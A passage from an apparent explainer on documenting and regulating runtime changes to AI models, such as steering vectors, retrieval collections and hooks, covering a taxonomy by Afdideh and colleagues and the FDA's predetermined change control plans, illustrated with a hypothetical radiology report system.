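| Standing instructions on the report's format | The model's input | Version-persistent |
| Stored steering vector | Activations | Each effect is transient, but the stored vector is version-persistent |

A reviewer can't tell from a log entry such as "fine-tuned on recent hospital data to incorporate new guidelines" whether the hospital changed the base weights, or whether the model learned the guidelines in training or looks them up. A reviewer who knows that the guidelines are stored in a separate collection can ask how often the hospital updates it and who checks the new version. Reviewers can ask the same questions about a vector file.

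The same document-lookup system may need little oversight in customer support and a great deal in a clinic, because the intended use and the risk are different. Afdideh and colleagues therefore don't claim that their categories decide what the law requires. They write that existing rules aren't always clear about how to treat updates to things like prompts and vectors, but they recommend documenting recurring updates.

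The taxonomy's labels may also not match the implementation. It lists ReFT as a permanent update to parameters, although ReFT leaves the model's own weights frozen. It lists LEACE the same way, but LEACE works just as well in a hook. Afdideh and colleagues allow for this by telling users to replace the standard entry with a description of what they actually built, and reviewers should insist on that description.

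#### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

Outside the EU, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use models submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes they expect to make to the models later. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make certain changes it covers without a new submission for each one. According to Afdideh and colleagues, a plan contains a description of the modification, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its impact.

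Suppose the company behind the radiology system wants to be able to adjust report length. Its plan could name the vector file and layer, limit the strength to between 0 and 1.5, and require a test on 500 past cases before every change. It could also forbid any setting that makes the model omit a finding it included without steering. Lowering the strength from 1.5 to 1.25 would then be a planned change, while a new vector or a strength of 2 would fall outside the plan. The agency would still have to decide whether to accept the plan.

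Tests of a runtime change should also cover switching it off. Afdideh and colleagues suggest that transient changes may need checks that the system resets. For a hook, this could mean comparing the logits from before it is attached with those from after it is removed.

The scheme deals with change more directly than the one-third test, because the manufacturer has to explain what it will alter and how it will know if something goes wrong. Its value depends on how detailed the plans are. Afdideh and colleagues cite reviews that found a persistent lack, in past and current FDA submissions, of the technical information needed to judge how reliable a model is and how it has changed. The scheme applies only to medical devices, so it wouldn't cover the firm's customer-service model.
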